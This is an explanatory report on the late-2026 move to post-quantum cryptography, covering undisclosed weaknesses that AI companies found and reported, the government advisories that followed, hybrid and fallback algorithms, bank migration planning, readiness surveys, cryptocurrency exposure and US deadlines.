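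CIRG recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because waiting would prolong the use of systems that a much smaller quantum computer could break. Organisations that adopt the standards should choose the highest security level each application can support. For ML-KEM, that means moving from the middle size to the largest, which adds 384 bytes to the browser's message and 480 to the server's. A website can easily handle the extra data. The NSA already requires the largest sizes of ML-KEM and ML-DSA for national security systems, which handle classified and military information.

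On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. It also told organisations to speed up their transition, starting with high-risk and critical systems.

Soghoian (2026), a privacy and security researcher, pointed out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST's statement of confidence seemed to cover only the published lattice work, not whatever the companies had disclosed in private. Anthropic and OpenAI partly addressed this two days later by saying that the secret findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, but outsiders cannot verify this.

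### The findings that remain secret

On 2 December the NSA advised operators of national security systems and their suppliers to "immediately accelerate" their transition, citing the companies' discoveries and its existing concerns about quantum computers. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto that such a warning was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

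The NSA's accompanying guidance asks operators to do several things:

- list the public-key algorithms they use
- modernise the systems that issue and check certificates
- decide what to do about equipment that nobody can update
- move TLS services to TLS 1.3 with approved settings.

It also tells them to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, some of which many websites use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA has long kept its list of approved algorithms short, so an algorithm left off the list has not necessarily been broken.

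In a second, less alarming statement the same day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote that the discoveries affect "some cryptography currently in use". In consultation with the companies, they had assessed that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. They still urged industry to upgrade quickly because AI was improving so fast.

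According to Tsai, British officials confirmed that the discovery exists and also saw no immediate threat. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), asked organisations with sensitive data, critical systems or complicated dependencies to speed up. He suggested adopting the centre's recommended TLS settings and asking cloud providers about their plans. For most others he recommended "a measured approach" and better general security. His advice is more specific than the American statements, since it means an ordinary business need not treat the news as an emergency.

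Eight technology companies backed the US government the same day. In OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle urged organisations to adopt NIST's algorithms as soon as possible. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said his company had received a briefing and that the matter was "a big deal". Rob Joyce, a former senior NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories and called the move a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency.

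The most informative account came from Anthropic and OpenAI on 5 December. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics, so the flaws have always been there and a software patch cannot remove them. The companies reported the flaws to the US government, restricted access to them and are not publishing their methods. Their own switch to post-quantum cryptography had been several years away, but they now plan to complete it in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems.

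That timetable is better evidence of concern than a general call to hurry, because the companies know the details and will bear the cost. It is weaker evidence about everyone else, because AI companies are prime targets for foreign intelligence services and have the engineers to move quickly.

Neither the companies nor the agencies have said which algorithms are weak, how much computing an attack would need, or what kind of computer it would run on. They also have not said whether an attacker could read recorded traffic, forge signatures, or both. Nobody outside these organizations knows whether another government or laboratory has made the same discovery. Soghoian asks whether the NSA knew beforehand, but he has no evidence that it did.

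Several experts told Geller on 3 December that nothing showed AI had cracked modern encryption (*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, 2026). The companies have since confirmed weaknesses, but a weakness can reduce the computation an attack needs and still leave the attack impractical. Cryptographers often call an algorithm "broken" as soon as someone finds an attack faster than its designers intended, even if no computer could carry it out.

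Because the details are secret, an organisation that depends on several old algorithms cannot tell which to replace first, and security teams have to plan from rumours. Soghoian fears an upgrade like the one before the year 2000, but rushed through without the years of planning and testing that one had, and warns that it could take important systems down. Publishing the details would help administrators set priorities, but it could also help attackers.

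### A second reason to leave the old algorithms

The withheld findings matter even to people who doubt that a CRQC is coming. Matthew Green may win his bet that there won't be one by 2035, but his data could still be at risk if someone breaks the old cryptography in another way. The z in Mosca's inequality should therefore be the time until anyone can break the algorithm by any method, and another possible method can only shorten that time.

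Suppose an organisation sees a 10% chance of a CRQC by 2030 and, independently, a 5% chance that a mathematical attack becomes practical by then. The chance of at least one is

1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 14.5%.

Both percentages are invented, because nobody outside a small group has a sound basis for estimating the second. Even a small extra chance matters for data that must stay secret for decades.

The findings also weaken the main argument for postponing the move to post-quantum signatures, which is that the old ones can't be forged before Q-Day. That is true only if no other attack breaks them first. Nobody has announced a practical forgery, but a company that scheduled its move for the early 2030s because it expected no quantum computer before then should review that plan.

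How much this matters depends on what an organisation is protecting. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin points out in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, but he does not worry that someone might read his Amazon purchase history by then. The NSA addressed its advice to operators of classified systems, who face a different threat from an online shop.

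The new algorithms may also have undiscovered weaknesses. Schneier (2026) writes in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that the urgency of the NSA's warning surprised him because the post-quantum algorithms "are all relatively new". If AI can find flaws in mathematics that people have studied for decades, it may find them in newer designs too. The events of late 2026 therefore favour moving quickly, but to a design that stays secure if one of the new algorithms fails.

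### How SIKE failed

A candidate replacement had failed suddenly before. SIKE, a post-quantum key exchange based on maps between elliptic curves, attracted engineers because its keys were unusually small. Its basic design dated from 2011. On 5 July 2022, NIST kept SIKE in its competition for further study. Less than four weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that recovered a key for the smallest version in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor. Longer keys did not prevent the attack, which broke the largest version within a day.

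The attack on SIKE used a theorem from 1997 that specialists in a different area of mathematics knew well. Years of public review missed the attack because nobody who knew the theorem had applied it to SIKE. AI models that can search across many areas of mathematics may find more such connections, in good designs as well as bad ones.

Lattice schemes have a much better record than SIKE. Cryptographers have used lattices since the 1990s, and many more people have tried to break them. The attack on SIKE also exploited extra information that SIKE revealed about its secret maps, and lattice schemes reveal nothing comparable. Anthropic's attack is also far from practical, whereas the attack on SIKE was practical the day it was published. SIKE's failure is therefore a poor guide to how likely ML-KEM is to fail, but it shows how little warning users might get.

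Earlier the same year, Ward Beullens, then at IBM, broke Rainbow, a signature scheme that had reached the final round of NIST's competition. He showed that a laptop could recover a key for the scheme's smallest version in a weekend. NIST had not standardised either scheme, so the damage was small. A comparable break of ML-KEM today would affect most people's web traffic.

### Hybrids or post-quantum algorithms alone

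Supporters of hybrids see the Google and Cloudflare trial as proof that the precaution works, because the trial's traffic was not exposed when SIKE was broken. Opponents think the older algorithm in a hybrid adds work and will soon be worthless. Governments also disagree about hybrids.

France's and Germany's cybersecurity agencies have recommended hybrids for years because the new algorithms have had less scrutiny than the old ones. Both make an exception for hash-based signatures, whose security they consider well understood. The NSA does not require hybrids in national security systems and generally prefers ML-KEM and ML-DSA alone. Britain's NCSC accepts hybrids as a temporary step toward using post-quantum algorithms alone.

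The NSA's case against hybrids rests partly on confidence in the new algorithms. In slides from March 2026, NSA official Stern (2026) expected no major revisions to the agency's approved list during the transition. The agency also argues that two algorithms need more code than one, and that attackers exploit mistakes in code more often than flaws in mathematics. A hybrid also requires a second migration later to remove the older algorithm, and running two algorithms can be a burden for devices with little memory.

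Cryptographers had the same argument at the IETF in 2025, over a draft by Deirdre Connolly that would let TLS use ML-KEM without an elliptic curve. Connolly wrote that the option was necessary for moving beyond hybrids and for users who want or need post-quantum security alone. Daniel Bernstein objected that dropping the elliptic curve saves almost nothing and removes the only protection if ML-KEM fails. He also distrusts the NSA's motives, because the agency has a history of promoting weakened cryptography.

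Bernstein's position is well supported on the web, where the protection of a hybrid is worth the small overhead. X25519 accounts for only 32 of the 1,216 bytes that a browser sends in the hybrid exchange, and browsers and servers already have well-tested code for it. If ML-KEM failed, an attacker could decrypt recorded connections that had used it alone, but recordings of hybrid connections would stay safe until someone could break X25519 too.

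The withheld findings might weaken that protection if they affect the older algorithm in a hybrid. But a properly built hybrid is still at least as strong as ML-KEM alone, so the findings are no reason to drop it. Systems should use an old algorithm only as a second layer.

Hybrids are less useful for signatures, because a website can switch schemes after a break and its past connections are not at risk. Hybrid signatures also need agreement on new certificate formats, which could slow down a migration that is already late. Hybrid signatures make more sense for devices that nobody can update to a new scheme after a break.

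American rules allow both approaches to key exchange. According to Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, Moody and colleagues confirm in their final transition report that hybrids can pass FIPS 140, the US testing scheme for cryptographic products. A company that sells to both American and European governments can therefore offer a hybrid, though some customers may also want ML-KEM alone.

The elliptic-curve part of a hybrid will stop adding protection after Q-Day, so a combination of two post-quantum algorithms based on different mathematics would last longer. CIRG encourages such hybrids and wants NIST and other bodies to standardise more varied designs, even if they are less efficient.

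### What the alternatives cost

The table compares ML-KEM with three alternatives at a similar level of security. FrodoKEM uses unstructured lattices. HQC and Classic McEliece rely on error-correcting codes. To break them, an attacker has to remove deliberate errors from a message without knowing the code's hidden structure or the secret used to add the errors.

| Key exchange | Mathematics | Public key | Encrypted secret |
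|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-768 | Structured lattices | 1,184 bytes | 1,088 bytes |
| HQC | Codes | About 4,500 bytes | About 9,000 bytes |
| FrodoKEM | Unstructured lattices | About 15,600 bytes | About 15,700 bytes |
| Classic McEliece | Codes | About 524,000 bytes | Under 200 bytes |

HQC is the most practical of the three for the web, though it sends about six times as much data as ML-KEM. Adding it to today's hybrid would increase the server's part of the key exchange from 1,120 bytes to about 10,100. A Merkle Tree Certificate with ML-DSA-44 would add nearly 4,500 bytes, bringing the total to about 14,600, almost exactly what a server can usually send before it has to wait for the browser. Names, dates and other details would push the reply over that limit and add a round trip.

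FrodoKEM has become more attractive since Anthropic's papers, because it avoids the structure that the new attack exploits. It would still add more than 30,000 bytes to each connection. Germany's agency already recommends both FrodoKEM and Classic McEliece as cautious choices. Classic McEliece descends from a design published in 1978, which has survived longer than most elliptic-curve systems. Its half-megabyte keys are too large to send at the start of every web visit, but two offices that connect every day could exchange keys once and keep them for a long time.

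For signatures, the finished alternative is the hash-based SLH-DSA. With its smallest version, the five signatures and two public keys in today's certificate format would take up

5 × 7,856 + 2 × 32 = 39,344 bytes,

compared with 14,724 for ML-DSA-44. A Merkle Tree Certificate with a landmark would cut the total to about 8,600 bytes, nearly twice the figure for ML-DSA-44. Signing is the harder problem. The version with the shortest signatures needs an enormous number of hash calculations for each one, and a busy web server has to sign every new connection.

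That drawback hardly matters for a company that signs a software update once a month, so SLH-DSA is already a realistic choice for firmware, where a failure would be hardest to repair. Key exchange has no finished fallback of this kind, because HQC is still in development and no practical scheme builds key exchange from hash functions alone.

### Crypto-agility

Crypto-agility is the ability to replace a cryptographic algorithm quickly without rebuilding the system around it. Suppose a medical laboratory sends test results to 200 hospitals, and in 2031 someone publishes a practical attack on ML-KEM.

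If the laboratory's programmers wrote ML-KEM into each of sixty programs and reserved exactly 1,184 bytes for the public key, they would have to find, rewrite and retest every program to switch to HQC, because its larger key would not fit in that space. Each hospital would have to change at the same moment as the laboratory or lose its connection.

An agile laboratory would have all its programs call one shared component for encryption. Each message would carry a label naming its algorithm, and the space for keys could grow. The switch would then go like this:

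1. The laboratory looks up which connections use ML-KEM in a list it already keeps.
2. It updates the shared component to support HQC as well as ML-KEM.
3. Each hospital installs the same update when it can. A connection uses HQC as soon as both ends support it.
4. When the last hospital has switched, the laboratory turns ML-KEM off.

The fourth step is easy to neglect. As long as the laboratory accepts both algorithms, an attacker may be able to force a connection to use the weak one, as happened with SSLv3. WireGuard avoids this by offering no choice of algorithms. If one fails, its designers intend to release a new version of the protocol, which everyone would have to install. This approach is simpler and safer in normal times but harder to coordinate in an emergency.

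Agility also doesn't protect test results that someone recorded before the switch. If the laboratory had used ML-KEM alone, an attacker could decrypt those recordings with the new attack. A hybrid would have protected them for as long as its other algorithm remained secure. The two precautions complement each other because a hybrid limits the damage before anyone discovers a flaw, and agility shortens the time needed to repair it.

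Vendors have been quick to promote cryptographic agility. Chris Hickman of Keyfactor, which sells tools for managing keys and certificates, told Otto that organisations can no longer deploy cryptography once and leave it in place. He expects critical infrastructure to have the most trouble, because many operators lack the money and staff to keep up. Some of their equipment cannot be updated at all. If an infusion pump has a public key burned into its chip, for example, its maker has to choose a cautious algorithm before building it.

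## What businesses have to do

A company's migration has six steps: find where it uses public-key cryptography, rank the systems, get dates from suppliers, upgrade, switch off the old algorithms and replace exposed passwords and keys. Suppose a mid-sized bank starts this work in January 2027. It runs its own data centre, buys its account software from a supplier and puts its website behind a content delivery network such as Cloudflare.

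### What the bank gets without acting

| Connection | Who has to upgrade | Does it change without the bank? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's browser to the content network | Browser maker and network | Yes, for key exchange |
| Content network to the bank's server | The bank | No |
| Files and databases in the cloud | Cloud provider, and often the bank's own programs | Partly |
| Programs inside the data centre | The bank and its software suppliers | No |
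| Payment messages to other banks | The payment network and all its members | No |
| Cash machines and card terminals | Manufacturer, then whoever runs them | No |

More upgrades will arrive through ordinary software updates. Many software makers sell to the US government, which is preparing post-quantum rules for its contractors. SecureWorld's *2030 Clock Is Ticking* (2026) expects these companies to pass the changes on to their commercial customers, which is plausible because few companies want to maintain two versions of a product. Customers such as banks still have to install the updates, and they may have to turn the new algorithms on.

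Google Cloud has set targets through the end of 2028, and Cloudflare through the end of 2027. Microsoft's plan from August 2025 aimed for 2033, but that was before the US government brought its own deadlines forward. These dates cover the providers' own services. A bank that runs a ten-year-old program on a server rented from Google is responsible for upgrading that program.

### Finding and ranking the old cryptography

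The bank can scan its network to see which algorithms its connections use, search its own code and list its certificates. None of these methods reveals a key inside a sealed product. According to Forrester's *Use The New Executive Order As A Canary For Enterprise PQC Migration*, cryptography is often buried in software libraries, login systems and services that security teams don't fully control.

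Ivezic (2026) estimates in *FINMA Quantum Guidance Puts a Mid-2027 Date on Swiss PQC Roadmaps* that a full inventory takes a large financial institution six months to a year. Taking inventory should become easier once suppliers provide a cryptographic bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the algorithms and keys in a product. US agencies are due to publish the minimum contents of such a list by March 2027. Forrester doubts that buyers will get one for old hardware. Without one, they would have to accept the gap, upgrade the firmware or replace the device.

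The bank then ranks what it has found by how long the data must stay secret and how much each key controls. Files on wealthy families come near the top, because a private bank may serve the same family for generations. The key that signs the bank's mobile app also ranks near the top. Card payments can wait a little longer. A cafeteria booking system belongs at the bottom, but it is a good place to practise the migration. The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *Advancing a Coordinated Roadmap for the Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) suggests using less critical systems as early pilots.

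### Waiting for suppliers, then upgrading

A mid-sized bank cannot upgrade its account software until the supplier releases a new version, and it has little power to hurry a large supplier. It needs separate dates from the supplier for post-quantum key exchange and signatures, and it should ask whether it will be able to switch off the old algorithms. The G7 Cyber Expert Group notes that smaller institutions depend more on suppliers, and that suppliers often reveal too little about their plans.

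Regulators can strengthen the bank's negotiating position with suppliers. In July the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA (2026), published guidance on the migration. It recommends that institutions require crypto-agility in all new outsourcing contracts for software and data, and add it to existing contracts as soon as they can. Ivezic expects this recommendation to influence the market faster than anything else in the guidance, because Swiss institutions buy from a small group of suppliers.

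The bank keeps its most valuable keys in hardware security modules, sealed devices that sign and decrypt without releasing the keys. Before the bank can upgrade a module, the manufacturer has to write new firmware and usually have it certified. The bank then tests the firmware, creates new keys under supervision and distributes the matching public keys to every system that relies on them. An older module may lack the memory or processing power for the new algorithms.

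Card terminals are harder to upgrade because they are spread across thousands of shops. Some can install new software over the network, but a technician has to visit the shop to replace any terminal that can't store the longer keys or that checks updates with a built-in key nobody can change.

Online banking is one of the easier places to start, because browser makers and content networks have already made the key-exchange part of the move easy for websites. Gayton (2026) reports in *LGT advances post-quantum migration with banking pilot* that the private bank LGT has tested hybrid key exchange on its live online-banking service without disrupting customers. The report comes from an event held by DigiCert, which sells certificates and post-quantum products.

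Payments between banks require the banks to migrate together. Meghji (2026) argues in *Is the U.S. Banking System Ready for a Post-Quantum Future?* that the hardest deadline for American banks comes from foreign supervisors and SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks. SWIFT plans a post-quantum release of its network, followed by a period for members to migrate, according to Keyfactor's *Post-Quantum Readiness for FinServ*. A bank that doesn't migrate in that period risks losing its connection to the network, whatever its own government requires.

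### Devices that cannot be upgraded

The bank's business customers may have worse problems. A controller that opens valves at a waterworks can stay in service for twenty years or more, and its processor may be too weak for the new algorithms. The operator can put a newer device in front of it to encrypt the traffic and accept commands only from known computers. This protects the connection, but the controller would still accept malicious firmware with a forged signature, so the operator also has to block remote updates or replace the controller.

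A car sold in 2026 may still be on the road in the 2040s. If a chip in the car can check only elliptic-curve signatures, the manufacturer could turn off updates over the mobile network and have garages install them. That would make a mass attack harder but would also slow down every ordinary security fix.

### Switching off the old algorithms

The bank can turn off the old signatures only when its slowest partner is ready, and earlier migrations show how long that can take.

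Certificate authorities once used the hash function SHA-1 when signing certificates. Researchers published a serious weakness in 2005, but the main browsers did not reject SHA-1 certificates until 2017. In 2016, after the ban on new SHA-1 certificates had begun, Mozilla let an authority issue a few more for the payment company Worldpay, because thousands of its card terminals could not accept anything newer.

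TLS 1.0 took just as long to retire. A better version, TLS 1.2, came out in 2008, but the main browsers didn't drop TLS 1.0 until 2020. The card industry told merchants to stop relying on it by June 2016, then gave them two more years.

Both changes took about twelve years, and each was simpler than the post-quantum migration, which replaces key exchange and signatures throughout a company. Hybrid key exchange spread much faster on the web, mostly because browser makers could turn it on through automatic updates. For cash machines and payment networks, the move away from SHA-1 is a better comparison than the web's adoption of hybrid key exchange.

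The last step is to replace the passwords, access tokens and symmetric keys that passed through the old connections. The bank's programs may hold thousands of these, some in scripts that nobody has opened for years. Changing one without knowing what depends on it can stop the overnight payment run, so this step needs the inventory too.

### How long it takes and what it costs

The table applies several estimates to a company that starts in January 2027. The first comes from a DigiCert survey reported in Security World Market's *Survey finds PQC preparation is stalling*. The others come from Ivezic, who cites FINMA's survey and a peer-reviewed study from December 2025.

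| Estimate | What it covers | Duration | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in DigiCert's survey (39%) | The transition | 3 to 5 years | End of 2029 to end of 2031 |
| Swiss institutions that have a roadmap | Critical data and processes | 4 to 5 years | End of 2030 to end of 2031 |
| 2025 study, small companies | Everything | 5 to 7 years | End of 2031 to end of 2033 |
| 2025 study, medium companies | Everything | 8 to 12 years | End of 2034 to end of 2038 |
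| 2025 study, large companies | Everything | 12 to 15 years or more | End of 2038 to end of 2041, or later |

If the study is right, a large bank that starts now will miss even a 2035 deadline for its last systems. It could still protect its most important systems by about 2031, so the order in which it protects them all matters more than the date it finishes.

The consultancy BCG estimates that the move will cost British banks $625 million to $1.2 billion, and puts the worldwide cost at up to $25 billion, according to CFi.CN's *AI威胁银行加密安全 英央行敦促加速后量子升级* (2026). BCG advises companies on projects like this, and the top of its range for Britain is almost twice the bottom. Much of the cost depends on timing. Replacing a cash machine at the end of its normal life adds little to the budget, while replacing it five years early means paying for a machine the bank didn't otherwise need.

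### How ready companies are

The best recent survey of financial firms is FINMA's. Between November 2025 and January 2026, it questioned 60 Swiss banks, insurers, asset managers and market operators. Ivezic reports the results:

- 72% had neither planned nor implemented any measures for quantum-safe encryption
- 20% had an active project
- 8%, or about five institutions, had a specific roadmap
- 60% were talking to their software suppliers about the transition or planned to
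- 43% had not decided whether to draw up a roadmap at all.

About two-thirds of respondents expected a quantum computer to break RSA-2048 within ten years, so ignorance of the threat doesn't explain the delay. The sample is small and comes from one country, and the survey closed before the Google and Oratomic papers appeared. But companies have little reason to understate their preparedness to their own regulator, so the low figures are believable.

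Surveys by companies that sell security products or advice have produced very different results. DigiCert (2026) reports that 87% of organisations are "planning, testing or implementing" post-quantum projects. Mitchell (2026), in *MHP survey finds firms racing to prepare for Q-Day*, describes a similar result from the consultancy MHP. But a survey for the security company Entrust, summarised in Ponemon Sullivan Report's *The 2026 Global Study on Postquantum and Cryptographic Security Trends*, found that only 38% were preparing, down from 41% a year earlier.

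| Survey | Respondents | What counted as a yes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINMA | 60 Swiss financial institutions | Any measure planned or implemented | 28% |
| Entrust | 4,149 IT and security leaders | "Preparing" for the threat | 38% |
| MHP | 1,060 IT experts at companies with 500 or more staff | Any action, from planning to full migration | About 87% |
| DigiCert | 1,001 people, in May 2026 | Planning, testing or implementing | 87% |

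All three sponsors benefit if customers believe that the threat is real and that competitors are ahead or unprepared. The questions also allow generous answers, so a company that has put the subject on next year's agenda could count as "planning". Even the size of Entrust's sample is unclear, because the country totals in the Ponemon Sullivan Report add up to 2,925, not 4,149. DigiCert's least flattering result, that actual deployment rose by only two percentage points in a year, is more useful. It fits the Bitsight scan, which found that a low share of web servers support the hybrid.

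### What the financial sector plans

The financial sector set most of its target dates before the Google and Oratomic papers. In January 2026 the G7 Cyber Expert Group, which advises finance ministers and central banks, published a non-binding roadmap that suggested migrating critical systems between 2030 and 2032 and everything else by 2035. FS-ISAC, through which financial companies share information about threats, proposes finishing critical uses as early as 2030 and the rest by 2035, according to American Banker's *FS-ISAC*. In July FINMA recommended that institutions have a roadmap by mid-2027 but let them choose their own completion dates.

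British regulators increased the pressure in December. On 1 December Katharine Braddick, who heads the regulator of British banks and insurers, told a parliamentary committee that recent cryptographic research worried her. Regulators urged companies to prepare contingency plans, according to Business Quarter's *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks* (2026). The next day the Bank of England told lenders at a meeting that they had to move faster, according to two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, as retold in The News International's *Bank of England urges lenders to upgrade quantum security without delay* (2026). CFi.CN reports that the central bank wants the banks most important to the financial system to upgrade ahead of the official 2031 date for critical systems. A mid-sized bank may not be in that group, but it exchanges payments with banks that are.

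### The risks of hurrying

A rushed migration can do more damage than the attack it is meant to prevent. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system over a weekend. Many could not use their accounts properly for days or weeks, and regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million. The project was unrelated to quantum computing, but it shows the risk of changing too many connected systems at once.

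The move to post-quantum cryptography also competes with ordinary security work for staff. In early December HSBC, Britain's largest bank, told all its technology staff to spend the rest of the year strengthening its cyber defences, according to CFi.CN, so other projects will presumably have to wait. A smaller bank that moved its few security specialists from fixing known flaws to replacing algorithms could become easier to attack in 2027, even if the new algorithms made it safer in 2032.

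These are good reasons not to change everything in a panic, but they don't justify waiting to start. Taking an inventory and writing to suppliers cannot cause an outage. Both also help with ordinary security, because they turn up expired certificates and forgotten servers. FS-ISAC warns that "crypto-procrastination" leaves unrealistically little time for later work, so a bank that delays to avoid a rushed migration may end up with one anyway. Starting early leaves more time to test the dangerous steps, which are switching off old algorithms and changing credentials.

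Bankers often compare the task to the year 2000 problem, when companies had to repair programs that stored years as two digits. Citi analysts quoted in *American Banker* call that a "relatively contained problem with a clear deadline". The post-quantum migration is broader and has no fixed date, so the work is easier to spread out but also to postpone.

### Cryptocurrencies

Google's March paper is mainly about cryptocurrencies, which depend heavily on elliptic curves and have no bank to reverse a theft. A cryptocurrency records who owns what in a blockchain, a public ledger kept by many independent computers. An owner spends coins by signing a transaction, so anyone who can forge the signature can take the coins permanently.

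Anyone can already see many of the public keys that a forger with a CRQC would need. Bitcoin can hide a public key behind a hash until the owner first spends the coins, but the keys for its oldest coins are visible, and people who reuse an address expose theirs. Ethereum accounts reveal their keys with the first transaction, and older accounts cannot change them. Babbush and colleagues recommend that Bitcoin users stop reusing keys as a first precaution. That would help against a quantum computer too slow to find a key while a transaction is waiting, but not against a faster one.

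A full solution needs new signatures, which take up much more space. The blockchain Algorand uses post-quantum Falcon signatures of about 1,280 bytes for some transactions, compared with 64 to 73 bytes for Bitcoin's current signatures. Bitcoin limits the size of each block of transactions, so fewer payments would fit in a block if signatures were larger. Raising the limit is contentious, and a dispute over it in 2017 led to the creation of a rival currency, Bitcoin Cash. Once Bitcoin adopted the new signatures, owners would have to move their coins to new addresses. Babbush and colleagues cite an estimate that this would take several months even if the network did nothing else.

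Some coins will probably never move. The researchers found that the 100,000 largest exposed Bitcoin addresses with no spending for at least five years hold about 2.3 million bitcoin, or 11% of the 21 million that can ever exist. The total includes most of the 1.7 million in the oldest type of address, about a million of which probably belonged to Bitcoin's unknown inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto. Five years without spending doesn't prove that an owner has lost the key, so some of these coins could still move to safety.

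| Option for the dormant coins | Effect | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | The first people with a CRQC can take them | Rewards thieves and could depress the price |
| Burn | The network stops anyone from spending them | Destroys the property of owners who miss the change |
| Hourglass | The network limits how fast anyone can spend them | Thieves still get them, only more slowly |
| "Bad sidechain" | Owners reclaim them with other proof of ownership | Some owners have no such proof |

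The Bitcoin community was still debating the first three options in April 2026, when Babbush and colleagues revised their paper and proposed the fourth. Nobody can order Bitcoin's users to accept a change, so any decision needs broad agreement. The researchers suggest that governments could also license the recovery of abandoned coins, much as they regulate the salvage of sunken treasure, and argue that banning recovery would leave the coins to criminals and hostile states.

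Ethereum was also still choosing its replacements that April. It needs a post-quantum scheme that can compactly combine signatures from about a million validators, the participants who sign to confirm new blocks. The non-profit Ethereum Foundation had been researching hash-based candidates. Babbush and colleagues expect Ethereum to move faster than Bitcoin because the foundation can coordinate the work. One of them, Justin Drake, works for the foundation, but Ethereum's history gives the claim some support. In 2016 its community rewrote the ledger to undo a large theft, although it refused a similar rescue two years later.

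Smaller blockchains have shown that post-quantum signatures work. The Quantum Resistant Ledger has used them since its launch in 2018. Algorand processed its first post-quantum transaction in 2025, though its nodes still use elliptic-curve cryptography when they vote on new blocks.

Issuers of stablecoins, digital tokens tied to currencies such as the dollar, can order an upgrade, as banks can. But a few administrators' keys control the whole currency, so an attacker would need to break only those. An issuer can also leave a blockchain that upgrades too slowly, but holders need time to move their money. When Circle withdrew its USD Coin from the TRON blockchain in February 2024, it gave them a year.

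## Government deadlines before and after April 2026

When the Google and Oratomic papers appeared, the US government aimed to finish its own migration by 2035. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that moved the deadlines for the most important civilian systems up to the end of 2030 for key exchange and the end of 2031 for signatures. Parts of the government were already working toward 2030, so the papers were at most part of the reason for the earlier dates. Most of the main deadlines outside the US were set before the papers appeared.

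### The plan for 2035

The 2035 date comes from National Security Memorandum 10, which President Biden signed in May 2022. The government was to reduce "as much of the quantum risk as is feasible" by that year, according to a later NIST draft quoted on *NIST's Roadmap*, a personal website. In December 2022, Congress passed a law requiring the government to set priorities, draw up plans and report progress, but the law set no deadline for finishing the move.

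In its draft transition report of November 2024, NIST proposed retiring the old algorithms from federal systems in two steps. An agency may still use a deprecated algorithm if it accepts the risk, but it may not use a disallowed one to protect new data. The draft would have deprecated RSA-2048 after 2030 and disallowed it after 2035. P-256 and RSA-3072, which are harder for ordinary computers to break, would have stayed fully acceptable until the end of 2035.

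That order made little sense as a defence against quantum computers, since P-256 is easier for them to break than RSA-2048. In *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, 2024), the mailing-list thread about the draft, Mike Gardiner found it odd that an algorithm could be acceptable a few months before NIST disallowed it. He suggested deprecating everything in 2030 or 2033. In March 2026 Regenscheid was still presenting 2030 and 2035 as NIST's proposed dates.

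### The June order

The order appeared on the White House website as Executive Order 14409, but it is Executive Order 14412 in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. NIST also uses 14412.

The deadlines apply to "high value assets" and "high impact systems". A high-impact system is one whose failure or exposure could do severe or catastrophic harm. Agencies have some flexibility in designating their own high-value assets, according to *The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. A database of tax records would probably qualify as one.

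The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued instructions two days after the order. Its director, Vought, added other systems with highly sensitive data to the priority list. Agencies must also support TLS 1.3 by 2 January 2030, a date set by an earlier order. The deadline for everything else is 2035, depending on the risk and on what suppliers offer.

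The order and the memorandum also set interim steps:

| Step | Due | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies name an official to lead the migration | 22 July 2026 | Not public |
| OMB issues instructions | 20 September 2026 | Done on 24 June |
| Agencies submit migration plans | 22 October 2026 | Not public |
| NIST starts a pilot on some of its own systems | 19 December 2026 | Not yet due |
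| NIST revises its product testing to make it faster | 19 December 2026 | Not yet due |
| Regulators propose a rule for contractors | 19 December 2026 | Not yet due |
| Agencies publish the minimum contents of a cryptographic bill of materials | 19 March 2027 | Not yet due |
| NIST completes the pilot | 31 December 2027 | Not yet due |

OMB was almost three months early. Agencies send their plans and the names of their migration leads to OMB and the National Cyber Director but don't have to publish them, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the agencies met those deadlines. The steps due on 19 December, especially the contractor rule, will be easier for the public to check.

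That rule would require "covered contractors" to comply with NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030. The order does not define that term, so Wiley Rein considers the effect on contractors and subcontractors unclear. The order sets a single deadline for contractors but gives agencies an extra year for signatures. Unless the final rule accounts for this difference, a contractor may need post-quantum signatures before the agency it works for does. A proposed rule is not binding, and regulators normally take comments before finalizing it.

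The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), describes an "accelerated, nationwide migration", but the order sets no deadline for power companies, hospitals or banks unless they are also covered contractors. For operators of critical infrastructure, it requires only that federal agencies help them draw up plans.

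### NIST's final timetable

NIST published its final transition report on 27 October. As Ivezic notes, it deprecates RSA and elliptic curves after 2030 at every approved key size. P-256 therefore loses the five extra years of full acceptance it had in the draft. NIST will still disallow all quantum-vulnerable public-key algorithms after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

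NIST warned that the June order's deadlines "leave little margin", according to Coker (2026), in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*. Its report advises agencies to consider the suppliers they depend on as well as their own systems, and to start with key exchange for data that is especially sensitive or must stay secret for a long time. NIST also notes in the report that earlier changes of cryptography took 10 to 20 years, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*. When the report came out, agencies had just over four years left to meet the key-exchange deadline.

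### Military and intelligence systems

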